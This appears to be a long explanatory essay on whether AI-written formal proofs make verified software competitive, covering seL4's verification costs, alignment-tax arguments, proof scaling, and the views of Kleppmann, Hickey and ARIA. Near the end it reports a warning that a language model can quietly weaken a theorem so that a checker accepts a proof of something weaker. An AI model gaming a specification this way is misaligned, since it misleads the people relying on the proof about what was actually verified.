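# Whether AI-written proofs make formally checkable AI work economically competitive

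## Formal restructuring and the competitiveness objection

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a computer program will behave. Engineers usually check software by running it on chosen inputs and reading one another's code, whereas a proof covers every possible input. Researchers have verified an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a few other large systems this way, but the work is so laborious and specialised that most of the software industry has never used the method. Since 2023, a number of AI researchers have proposed basing AI safety on formal verification. An AI system would deliver important work together with a proof, and a small trusted program would check the proof before anyone relied on the work. The usual objection is that a company working this way would lose to companies that did not. AI systems now write such proofs, which may or may not answer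 that objection.

### One small program

Take a function that must return the larger of two numbers, a favourite of textbooks and the example in Frama-C's *ACSL tutorial*, an introduction to a language for stating what C programs must do. In simplified notation, the program and its specification look like this:

```
max(x, y):    if x > y, return x; otherwise return y

must hold (1):    result ≥ x  and  result ≥ y
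must hold (2):    result = x  or   result = y
```

The two numbered lines are the specification, a statement in a formal language of what a program must do or must never do. Both lines are postconditions, which must be true when the function finishes. Many functions also need a precondition, which must be true before they start. For example, a function that divides x by y needs y to be nonzero, while max works on any two numbers.

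The proof has two cases. If x is greater than y, the program returns x; otherwise it returns y. In each case the result is at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them, so both lines hold for every input. Testing could not practically cover every input. If x and y are 32-bit integers, there are 2^64 pairs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years. Testing every line of the code doesn't help much either. *seL4*, a paper on the verification of the operating-system core of that name, gives the example of a fragment that divides x by y if x is smaller, and y by x otherwise. Two well-chosen tests run every line and every branch, but the fragment still divides by zero when x is 0 and y is −1, or when x is −1 and y is 0.

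The specification needs line (2), even though it looks almost too obvious to write down. With only line (1), a function that returned the larger number plus a thousand would satisfy the specification, and its proof would be valid. A programmer working through an exercise in 2013 posted a version of max with only line (1), although the program itself was correct (jbranchaud, 2013). A mistake in the specification can also make the proof of a correct program fail. In a set of course slides, Swaminathan (2020) used an automatic tool to prove max correct in five milliseconds. The tool found no proof when the program wrongly added one to its answer, but it also found none when the program was left alone and the case in which the two numbers are equal was deleted from the specification. A failed proof may therefore mean a bad program, a bad specification or a proof that the tool could not find,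 and somebody has to work out which.

### The tools, and what they take on trust

For larger programs people use two main kinds of tool. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, is a program in which someone writes out the proof in full detail and the machine checks it. The part that accepts or rejects the proof is its kernel, which designers keep small so that experts can inspect it. (The word also means the core of an operating system, and seL4 is a kernel in that other sense.)

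An auto-active verifier, such as Dafny, Verus or SPARK, spares the programmer most of the proof writing. The programmer annotates the code, and the tool turns the code and annotations into logical formulas. An SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether formulas over numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied, then searches for the proof. For max, the specification is the only annotation needed. A function that finds the largest number in a long list also needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. In this case, the invariant is that the stored number is the largest of those seen so far. Inventing the right invariant for a complicated loop can be hard. The introductory guide to Dafny acknowledges that the programmer's burden moves from writing bug-free code to writing bug-free annotations.

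Whatever the tool, a proof shows what it appears to show only if its trusted base is correct. The trusted base consists of the checker, the specification, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, and the assumptions about the hardware. With an auto-active verifier, it usually also includes the translation into formulas and the solver, both large programs. The seL4 engineers list the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the machine as things they assumed to be correct. By their account, the proof rules out the C code as a place where an attacker might find a way in, but not the assumptions or the specification.

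### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Checking it means going through the steps once. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites the checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics. The checker is 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof.

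Finding a proof means searching through strings of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. If each symbol could be one of only two, a proof of 40 symbols would be one among 2^40 candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. Guessing the right halfway point splits the task into two proofs of 20 symbols, which leaves 2^20 + 2^20 candidates, or about 2.1 million. Much of the skill in proving lies in guessing halfway points, and this was one reason Tegmark and Omohundro gave for expecting language models to be good at it. For software with unbounded memory, most interesting questions are undecidable, which means that no algorithm is even sure to finish with the correct answer for every program (Donaldson 2026).

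Because of this asymmetry, nobody needs to trust whoever wrote a proof. If a language model confidently produces a false step, the checker rejects the attempt and the model has to try again, which wastes only some computing time. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) counts proof scripts among the best uses of language models for this reason. People also need not understand the proof or the program, as long as they understand the short checker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares the situation to recognising a needle once someone has pulled it out of the haystack.

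None of this applies to the specification. No checker can compare a formal statement with what its writer meant, and an author who is free to change the specification can get a proof of something worthless past any checker. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker. They want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete.

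### What formal restructuring asks of a developer

Formal restructuring means changing a task so that its result comes with a proof that a trusted program can check against a formal specification. For example, a developer who wants login software from an AI system also asks for a proof that nobody can get in without valid credentials. The AI system can remain a black box because the proof is about its output.

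Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal is the more sweeping of the two most relevant here. They divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does. Neural networks would help with discovery, but they consider the inside of a language model too messy to verify, so the final system would generally be conventional code carrying its own proof. Hardware would be built to run only code that comes with a proof. They argue that writing the code and proving it correct are currently the hard steps, and that AI must take them over for the scheme to work at scale.

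They give two different answers on cost. They expect no loss of performance from replacing a network with verified code that does the same job, because they think networks get their power from how they learn rather than how they run. That is a conjecture, and it assumes that someone can extract the code from the network. They concede "possibly large amounts of expense" for building the whole infrastructure, but weigh this against a world economic output of $105 trillion and the survival of the species. This argument has some force for humanity as a whole, but a single company deciding whether to pay for proofs is in a different position, because it would bear the expense and share the benefit with everyone, including its rivals.

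Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that each have three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. For a machine that synthesises DNA, the world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from a given sequence stays under a fixed limit. Nobody knows how to write that world model in full. For a program that translates C into Rust, the world model consists of only some constraints on the inputs and on what an attacker can do, so ordinary software is a much easier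 place to start.

They too admit that verification is expensive. Verifying even simple properties of software imposes "a very high burden" today because the work takes rare expertise, and they hope that AI systems of limited ability can do most of it. They also argue that thorough empirical testing has to be paid for again with each new AI system, whereas specifications and verification methods can be reused, so each additional system costs little to verify. They therefore expect guaranteed safe AI to stay competitive with AI that has no guarantees, but they offer no figures. The reasoning is sound for the parts that carry over from one system to the next, but a new system also needs a new proof, and how cheap that proof can be is still in dispute.

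### The competitiveness objection

The competitiveness objection is that formal restructuring takes so much money or time that those who adopt it lose to those who do not. Someone can raise this objection while accepting that the proofs are valid and the specifications are good. The added expense or delay can take three forms, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

A verified system may be too expensive to build, because people or machines must write specifications and proofs that a competitor skips. The usual example is seL4, whose 8,700 lines of C needed about 20 person-years of proof. A verified system may also take so long to prove that a competitor wins the customers first. Or it may run too slowly, if it must pass a formal check before each action or use a simpler, weaker method because nobody could verify a better one.

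All three come from a broader discussion of AI safety. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that a careful project takes longer because it needs extra code and testing and cannot always use the fastest method. Such a burden is called an "alignment tax". The essay *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* traces the idea to Yudkowsky and credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with popularizing it. The tax includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. It can range from zero, which leaves no reason to deploy the unsafe system, to the loss of everything that made the system useful. According to the reference entry *Alignment Tax*, Christiano's two answers are to persuade those concerned to pay the tax or to find ways of lowering it, and AI-written proofs are an example of the second.

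Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, split the problem into cost, date and performance. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides it in nearly the same way, into development, time-to-deployment and performance taxes. These match the three forms above fairly well, though Kokotajlo counts the expense of operating a system under cost. The essay quantifies the performance tax as the extra computation the safer system needs to do as well as the other one. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better, the tax is 100 per cent. According to the essay, even 10 per cent might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch suppliers easily.

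For proof in particular, the worry about running speed is older than the current proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a general AI would keep to its goals unless the design used "infeasibly much computational resources".

How much each form matters depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo imagines a race in which the first system past some threshold improves so fast that it decides the outcome; a project that is twice as capable and half the price, but 100 days late, loses. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, a delay of 100 days hardly matters, and price and performance matter more. Some work has no direct competitor. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* points out that if safety research done by AI would take 1 per cent of the cost of developing a new model, a tax of 1,000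 per cent on that research would raise it only to 11 per cent. The tax can also be negative. In human evaluations, people on average preferred a small version of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to a model more than a hundred times its size without that training. Proof might pay for itself in a similar way if buyers valued the result enough.

### The cost comparison

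Whether verified work can compete comes down to two sums:

```
verified route   = code + specification + proof + upkeep + run-time checks
unverified route = code + testing + human review + expected loss from defects
```

Upkeep is the work of updating the specification and proof whenever the program changes. The expected loss is the sum, over all possible defects, of the damage each would do multiplied by its probability. Both sides of the comparison also include the business lost to delay. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the verified route, because a verified program can still do harm through a gap in its specification or a fault in the trusted base, and careful developers will keep testing for both.

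According to Kleppmann, formal verification is rare because, for most systems, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them. He adds that users, rather than developers, bear much of the cost of bugs. Verification can therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the firm deciding whether to do it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that specification, proof, upkeep and run-time checks for a component cost $100,000. Without verification, testing and review would cost $30,000, and the expected loss from defects would be $200,000, of which the developer would bear a tenth. Verifying the component would save society $130,000, but the developer does not verify it, because the unverified route costs the developer only $50,000 beyond the code itself. If AI cuts the cost of verification to $40,000, verification becomes cheaper for the developer too.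 But AI can also test and review code. If it cuts that cost from $30,000 to $5,000, the unverified route costs the developer $25,000, and verification is again more expensive.

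## What formal verification cost before AI

Arguments about the cost of formal verification nearly always go back to the seL4 kernel. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, designed it and proved its C code correct between 2005 and 2009. The team published its effort in unusual detail, and people have since quoted it as anywhere from 8 to 30 person-years (years of one person's full-time work) and from $127 to $700 per line of code. The figures differ mainly because they count different things. How much AI would have to save depends on which figure is the right baseline.

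### What the team proved

A kernel runs with full access to the hardware, so nothing protects the rest of the machine from a mistake in it. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only a few jobs, such as passing messages between programs and controlling access to memory, and leaves device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. The 2009 proof covered 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C and left out the 1,200 that start the machine, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page kept by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel.

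The team wrote the specification at two levels. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, describes what each kernel operation does. For scheduling, it requires only that the kernel pick some thread (a sequence of instructions within a program) that is ready to run, or else the idle thread. The executable specification describes how the kernel picks. Threads take turns in order of priority, and the kernel keeps a queue for each priority. A tool generated this specification's 13,000 lines of Isabelle from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The engineers then rewrote the prototype by hand in C, because they wanted a fast kernel and Haskell needs a supporting program much bigger than seL4 itself.

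The proof shows that each level refines the one above it. The abstract specification allows everything the executable specification can do, and the executable specification allows everything the C code can do. *seL4* reduces this to single steps. If the two levels are in matching states and the lower one takes a step, the upper one must have a step that leads to matching states again. The first refinement took 110,000 lines of proof and the second 55,000. Frameworks, libraries and automatically generated proofs bring the total to about 200,000 lines.

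If the compiler, the hardware and the other unproved parts work properly, seL4's C code can never follow a null pointer, overflow a buffer or get stuck in an endless loop. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before work on its proof began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Even with this proof, programs might still pass secrets to one another through covert channels, and the team later wrote further proofs to rule some of these out.

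Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) estimate in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that 80 per cent of the effort in the first refinement went into invariants about the kernel's data, for example that every link in a list points back to the right neighbour. Invariants took so much effort because any operation in the kernel might break them, including operations with no obvious connection to the data they describe.

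### Counting the person-years

The 2014 article also has the fullest breakdown of the effort up to the completion of the proof:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design and testing | 2.0 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| General frameworks, tools and libraries | 9.0 |
| The two specifications | 0.5 |
| First refinement proof | 8.0 |
| Second refinement proof | 3.0 |
| Total | 22.7 |

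Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5, usually quoted as "20 person-years". Excluding work on the general tools, the proof took 11 or 12 person-years, depending on rounding and whether the specifications are included.

Sources disagree about what the equally common figure of 25 person-years covers. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, describes it as the effort spent on verification, including exploratory work and models that the team never used. Trustworthy Systems describes it as the total for design, documentation, implementation and verification. Heiser, the leader of the research group, breaks it down in his 2009 slides, *8,700 LoC 1 Microkernel 0 Bugs*, into 2 person-years of design, a few months on the C code, 12 person-years on the kernel proof and 10 on frameworks, which comes to a little over 24. The 25 therefore almost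 certainly includes building the kernel, and it probably exceeds 22.7 because of rounding and discarded work.

All of these numbers are approximate. Klein and colleagues call the table's figures rough, conservative estimates, and they went through each contributor's effort week by week only for some later proofs. Other writers have misread the numbers. A 2012 article claimed that a system like seL4 cost 25 times as much as one with no verification, testing or quality control. On the seL4 mailing list, Toby (2015), a member of the group, suggested that the claim came from the raw figure of 25 person-years, since a rough kernel might take about one person-year. He recommended the 2014 article as the authoritative source.

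The team expected a second kernel of the same kind to take much less work. Klein and colleagues estimate 6 person-years for the proof, or 8 including the kernel. Klein separately estimates 8 to 10, and Trustworthy Systems estimates under 10. Most of the reduction comes from reusing the tools. But for the estimate of 6, Klein and colleagues also assume that the specifications and proofs would go almost twice as fast, and for the separate estimate, Klein assumes the same team would do the work. A company without such an experienced team would have to find or train one first.

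The half person-year listed in the table for specification probably understates the work it took to get the specifications right. The first refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes fixed mistakes, and the rest made the proof easier. The team presumably counted this work as proof.

The first proof made later ones easier. Proving integrity, the property that no program can change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months, because the team could prove it about the abstract specification and use the refinement proof to extend it to the C code. The team estimates that proving it directly about the C code would have taken about ten times as long. Proving confidentiality took another 40.7 person-months. Adding these two proofs, a proof about the compiled binary code, and two smaller pieces of work brings the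 total to about 31 person-years. These figures exclude the work of updating the proof when the kernel changes.

The project also illustrates the other two forms of the competitiveness objection, delay and slower software. Design and proof together ran from April 2005 to July 2009, although the C code took only two person-months. A competitor willing to ship unproved code could probably have released it well before then. The loss of speed was small. On the same hardware, passing a message takes 227 processor cycles in the verified kernel, 188 in the team's best unverified version, and 206 in OKL4, a commercial kernel with a hand-written assembly path. Klein and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but say that proving each small optimisation brings diminishing returns.

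### From person-years to dollars

The calculation behind the best-known price is short:

```
25 person-years × $200,000   = $5,000,000
$5,000,000 ÷ 7,500 lines     ≈ $670 per verified line
```

Ganssle published roughly this sum in October 2009 in *Getting it Right*, a column for engineers of embedded systems. He rounded it to $700 per line and compared it with ordinary firmware, the software built into devices, which he put at $20 to $40 per line for an entire project. On these numbers, verified code costs 17 to 33 times as much. The difficulty of writing kernels explains little of the gap, because at the same $200,000 per person-year, building seL4 without the proof cost about $51 per line, not far above Ganssle's range.

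Klein also arrives at about $700 per line for the 25 person-years, and under $350 for the 12 that went into the kernel proof. The 2014 article gives $362 per line for the whole 22.7 person-years, and $127 for the 8 that a repetition would need. The total amount of work is nearly the same in both, but the 2014 cost per line is about half as high because the price of labour is lower. Heiser's slides put the 25 person-years at $6 million, or $240,000 each. The $362 figure implies only about $139,000 per person-year, if the cost is spread over all 8,700 lines.

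The team's favourite comparison was with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products. An industry rule of thumb puts the cost of the sixth of its seven levels at $1,000 per line of code, or $8.7 million for a system the size of seL4. By this comparison, seL4 was cheaper and had stronger evidence, since even the scheme's highest level requires formal proof only about the design, not the code. Klein admits that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the Common Criteria mostly concern security, whereas his team proved functional correctness, and because certification involves much more than verification. But he argues that functional correctness is at least as hard to prove as a single security property, and that verification is the most expensive part of certification.

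The team's 2009 paper mistakenly gave the rule of thumb as $10,000 per line, which made seL4's cost advantage look much larger than it was. Heiser's slides compared $87 million at that rate with $6 million for seL4, and Ganssle repeated the $10,000. In 2014 Klein and colleagues called it an "embarrassing typo". At the correct figure of $1,000, seL4 cost about 30 per cent less than the rule of thumb. Even the $1,000 may rest on few cases, since Ganssle and Heiser both trace a figure of that size to one company, Green Hills.

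*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a white paper by NICTA and General Dynamics, a defence contractor that planned to use seL4 in its products, claimed that formally verified systems then cost $200 to $400 per line of critical code. The upper end is close to the 2014 article's $362, or $440 with the security proofs. The lower end is a forecast of what a repetition would cost. The white paper describes this lower figure as comparable to the cost of similar low-assurance software, which is generous, because according to the article it cites, a repetition would take twice as long as a conventional kernel.

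Heiser returned to the subject on his blog, microkerneldude. In microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), he put seL4 at under $400 per line and at only two to three times the cost of Pistachio, a well-engineered kernel from another university group that made no claims of assurance. He wrote that the $400 left out the one-off investment in tools, but the 2014 article's $362 includes it. Without the tools, the price at the same rate would be about $220. The factor of two to three does fit if one omits the tools and takes Pistachio's reported 6 person-years as the base. Other choices give very different multiples:

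| Verified kernel | Unverified kernel | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 22.7 person-years, everything included | 2.2, building seL4 itself | 10 |
| 22.7, everything included | 4, estimate by a program that works from line counts | 5.7 |
| 13.7, without the general tools | 6, Pistachio | 2.3 |
| 8, forecast for a repetition | 4, the same estimate | 2 |

A company deciding today can reasonably leave out the cost of the tools, because they already exist for C and Isabelle, but one working in a language or on hardware that nobody has modelled would have to pay for similar tools. The effort to build an unverified kernel is harder to estimate. The closest match is the 2.2 person-years that the same people needed for the same kernel, but that figure excludes the years of bug-hunting that follow the release of unproved code. Heiser makes the same point about Pistachio's 6 person-years. A multiple of two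 to three therefore seems fair for an expert team that already has its tools and competes with careful engineers, but it is much too low against a competitor who writes ordinary firmware and lets customers find the bugs.

### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

The other large verified program of that period is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code does. Donaldson reports that it consists of 42,000 lines of Coq, as Rocq was then called. About 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 describe the meaning of the languages, and 32,000 are proof. CompCert therefore has a little over five lines of proof for each line of compiler, while seL4 has about 19 for each line of code. Researchers often compare later systems by this ratio, but the almost fourfold difference does not necessarily mean that the work on CompCert was that much more efficient.

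In microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Heiser calls the ratio of proof to code meaningless. He gives the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the proof showed only that the output has the right length and is in ascending order, a function that ignored its input and returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. If it also showed that every number in the output occurs in the input, a function that turned 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 would still pass. A full specification also requires each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each added requirement lengthens the proof without changing the code, so the ratio rises as the guarantee gets stronger. A team can therefore improve its ratio by proving less, or by choosing a longer sorting algorithm if the proof doesn't grow in proportion.

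Heiser also gives the size of the specifications, in thousands of lines, for several systems:

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

CertiKOS is an operating-system kernel, and SeKVM is the verified core of a program for running virtual machines. People wrote the proofs for both in Coq. Ironclad is a set of secure applications written in Dafny, where an SMT solver does much of the proving. CertiKOS needed slightly less proof per line of code than seL4, but twice as much per line of specification. Heiser's preferred explanation for seL4's long proof is that seL4 has by far the largest specification and so does the most complicated job. He led the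 group that built seL4 and has an interest in the answer, but the sorting example is valid regardless of who presents it.

He also objects to the common summary of seL4 as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, because those figures include the reusable tools and the automatically generated proofs. His own group, Trustworthy Systems, adds to the confusion by describing all 200,000 lines as manually written.

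### How the cost grows with size

A ratio of proof to code helps predict cost only if a program twice as long needs twice as much proof. Evidence from seL4 suggests it needs more than twice as much. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues summarise three studies of the group's own records. Specification length grew in proportion to code length, and effort grew in proportion to proof length. But proof length grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement proved, measured by the number of distinct definitions it depends on. The researchers found this last relationship in four parts of the seL4 proof and in two other large Isabelle projects.

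The number of checks in a proof grows faster than the system, because a larger system has both more invariants and more operations that might break them, and the proof must check each invariant against each operation. With 10 invariants and 10 operations there are 100 combinations, and with 20 of each there are 400.

Suppose that the 11 person-years for seL4's own proofs grew with the square of the system's size:

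| Lines of code | Person-years if cost grows in proportion | Person-years if cost grows with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 8,700 | 11 | 11 |
| 17,400 | 22 | 44 |
| 87,000 | 110 | 1,100 |
| 870,000 | 1,100 | 110,000 |

At $200,000 per person-year, proving the 87,000-line system would cost $220 million, and the cost per line would rise from about $250 to about $2,500. If a tool cut the cost of every proof by a factor of ten, the same budget would cover a system only about three times as large.

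The table is an illustration, and the studies do not justify using it as a forecast. The pattern was much weaker until the researchers ignored definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. The growth rate also varied widely between projects. A later study of about 200 entries in an archive of Isabelle proofs found a good fit in only about 50, although software verification was well represented among the best fits. The three studies measured different things, so nobody has shown directly that the effort for a whole system grows with the square of its code. All the data come from handwritten proofs, so the pattern may differ for SMT solvers.

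Engineers can avoid much of this growth if they can divide a system into independent parts. Ten modules the size of seL4, each with its own specification and proof, would take 110 person-years instead of 1,100. The actual saving would be smaller, because the modules' specifications together are longer than a single specification for the whole system, and somebody must also prove that the modules work together correctly. seL4 itself would be hard to divide this way. Heiser describes a microkernel as what remains after removing everything easy, with almost every part depending on every other.

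File systems are easier to divide. Heiser's group built one called BilbyFS in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the translation is correct. According to the 2016 post on microkerneldude, the group verified two of its functions, 500 lines of Cogent in all, with 7,500 lines of proof. This took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, against 1.4 for seL4. Heiser acknowledges that some of that gain may reflect the small sample. But a pure square law would have predicted less than a tenth of seL4's rate for so little code, so small proofs evidently require some effort that does not shrink with the square of their size. The file systems also loaded the processor about twice as much as hand-written C, which Heiser expected a better compiler to fix.

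In 2016 he was confident that within a few years verified software would cost no more than ordinary software. By 2025 he did not expect the cost of verifying a kernel like seL4 to fall significantly soon. He was comparing hand-written proofs with SMT solvers and did not consider proofs written by language models.

Klein thought a full proof of correctness infeasible for systems of millions of lines and proposed verifying only the parts on which security depends. His example is a device that connects a terminal to either of two secret networks and must never let information pass between them. It runs unverified, untrusted copies of Linux, each about a million lines long. A manager program of about 2,000 lines deletes the copy connected to one network before starting a fresh copy for the other, and seL4 prevents either copy from reaching anything else. At seL4's rate of 1.4 person-years per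 thousand lines, verifying the manager would take about three person-years.

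## The view that AI removes the cost obstacle

In 2025 Heiser doubted that the cost of verifying a kernel would fall soon, but he was thinking of proofs by people and SMT solvers. That December, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann considered the same seL4 figures in light of language models and predicted that formal verification would become an ordinary part of software engineering.

### Kleppmann's argument

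Kleppmann calculates that seL4 took 23 lines of proof and half a working day per line of code. He guesses that only a few hundred people know how to write such proofs. Proofs were so expensive that most developers were better off living with bugs, partly because users bore the cost of those bugs. But he doesn't think making developers pay for their bugs would have changed much, since proofs would still have been too expensive. He therefore sees the price of proof as the main obstacle, and he thinks AI is about to lower it. Language models already write proof scripts with a specialist guiding them, and he expects full automation within a few years. This forecast is an extrapolation, and he gives no prices for AI-written proofs.

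He also expects AI to increase the demand for proof. Someone has to check that AI-written code works, and he would much rather have the AI system prove it than have people review it. The proof checker is a small program that has itself been verified, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing. He would choose AI-written code with a checked proof over handwritten code, and programmers would no longer need to read the AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

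The saving on review matters more to his case than he points out. A developer bears only part of the loss from bugs but pays the whole cost of reviewing its own code. For the invented component described earlier, testing and review cost $30,000 and the developer's share of the expected loss is $20,000. If a proof replaces all the testing and review and prevents the loss, the developer gains from any verification that costs less than $50,000. If the developer still has to do all the testing and review, verification must cost less than $20,000 for the developer to gain.

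Kleppmann concedes that the challenge will move to the specification, because making sure that the proved properties are the ones people cared about still takes expertise and careful thought. But he argues that writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. AI might also translate between formal and ordinary language, and he considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable. The comparison with handwritten proof is a good reason to expect verification to cost less than it used to, but it doesn't settle whether verified work can compete, because a rival may write no formal specification at all. Kleppmann suspects that the last barrier will be cultural, with engineers slow to notice that the methods have become practical.

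### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

Proponents of this view argue that writing proofs was most of the cost of formal verification, and that AI can write them far more cheaply than people can. They hold that errors in AI-written proofs are harmless because a trusted checker will catch them. They add that a proof saves the human review that AI-written code would otherwise need.

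Therefore: cost no longer prevents verified work from competing.
```

Without the premise about review, the argument shows only that verification will cost much less than before. Even a cheap proof is an extra expense compared with skipping it, unless it replaces something a competitor without a proof has to buy or prevents losses that competitor has to bear. The conclusion also assumes that the rest of the verified route (specification, upkeep and run-time checks) stays cheap, and that the developer who pays for the proof receives enough of the benefit.

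seL4's records support the premise about cost, up to a point. Writing the specifications took little of the effort, but work on the proof then led to hundreds of changes in them, and AI would have to take over some of that thinking as well as the proof writing.

Some of the more persuasive testimony that AI can write these proofs comes from people who used to write them by hand. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by one of the developers of the verified compiler CertiRocq, describes a proof about one step of that compiler. The developer had attempted it by hand some years earlier and given up because it would take too long. In February 2026 the language model Claude Opus 4.6 completed it in about four days and 7,800 lines, whereas a comparable proof had taken the developer several months. The developer wrote none of the new proof, but chose which part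 the model should work on next and explained the reasoning when it got stuck. The model could also imitate the comparable proof, so the experiment does not show how long a proof without a precedent would take.

Google DeepMind took on a much larger project in late 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, its AI agents wrote millions of lines of Lean to verify the messaging app Signal's compiled encryption library, and flagged about 1 per cent of the codebase for people to review. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that the project took four weeks, covered only parts of the protocol and benefited from earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation. DeepMind did not disclose the cost, so the project is good evidence that AI can write long proofs about widely used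 software, but not that it can do so cheaply.

As the CertiRocq developer warns, a language model can quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, and the checker will accept a valid proof of the weaker theorem. So errors in a proof are harmless only if someone fixes the theorem statement in advance or compares it with the intended one afterwards.

### Hickey's stronger claim

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) argues that formal verification stops being an overhead once AI does the work. Hickey, a formal methods specialist who helped build a proof system around 2000, spent five weeks in the summer of 2026 directing a small group of AI agents that produced a large body of formal mathematics, a verified compiler and the design of a simple processor. He concludes that when AI output is fast, cheap and fallible, the proof assistant's kernel is "not a tax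 on production but the precondition for it".

Hickey's reasoning concerns human attention. The agents wrote over 320,000 lines of Lean in 37 days, or about 8,600 lines a day. At an assumed reading speed of 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 43 hours to read one day's output. Without a checker, Hickey would have had to slow the agents to his reading speed or rely on work that nobody had examined. Because the kernel checked every proof, he read none of them and spent his time choosing the theorem statements and designing the system.

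Kleppmann and Hickey both want to spare people from reviewing AI output, but they differ on cost. Kleppmann treats verification as an expense that developers will accept when it costs less than the bugs and review it saves. Hickey sees it as a way to increase how much one person can produce, so it could be worth having even if proofs stayed fairly expensive. Kleppmann was predicting what the software industry would do, while Hickey was reporting on a project he had finished. If Hickey is right about commercial software too, developers who don't verify will be at a competitive disadvantage to those who do.

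Hickey's method leaves people to make sure that a specification describes what the human wants and that a theorem means what its reader thinks it means. Before any work starts, the agents criticise a plain-language statement of the goal and interview the human about it, and the answers become the requirements. For each task, the agents must then return a program, a specification, a proof, a set of tests and a "certificate", which restates the specification in simpler terms. The kernel also checks that the specification implies the certificate, so the certificate may omit part of what the agents proved but never states more than they proved. Agents may not weaken a statement to make it easier to prove.

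The claim is most convincing for mathematics, which made up most of the project's output. A mathematician who publishes a theorem needs the proof to be right, so someone has to check it. A software company that skips formal verification has no proofs to check. It only has to decide whether the code is good enough to sell, and it can use tests, other AI systems or customer complaints to find out. To show that AI-written software can't be used without verification, Hickey would have to establish that these cheaper methods fail, and he did not run that comparison. His own project also used a good deal of AI output without a Lean proof behind it. In the first version of the processor design that he submitted, about two thirds of the storage elements came from hardware code that the agents had written directly, and only one third from designs generated through checked Lean.

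He makes the claim only for settings where AI output is fast, cheap and fallible, and he does not expect one expert's experience to show what other people or teams would achieve. He also has no figure for how much verification added to the cost, because he withdrew the only one he had computed after a repeat run changed it by a factor of 52.

### ARIA's call for proposals

The optimistic view also has government funding. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's call for proposals of 20 May 2026, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million to test whether formal methods combined with AI can make strong cyber defence practical at scale. The call argues for checking on the grounds that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

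ARIA also argues that AI makes bugs more expensive, a reason Kleppmann did not give. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers can use such models too. Nora Ammann, who directs the programme, argues in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, but attackers can strike before defenders get each fix installed. The expected loss from defects in unverified software would then rise while the cost of proof fell. The rise in expected loss is less certain than the fall in the cost of proof, because developers can make unverified software safer by running the same models on their code before releasing it.

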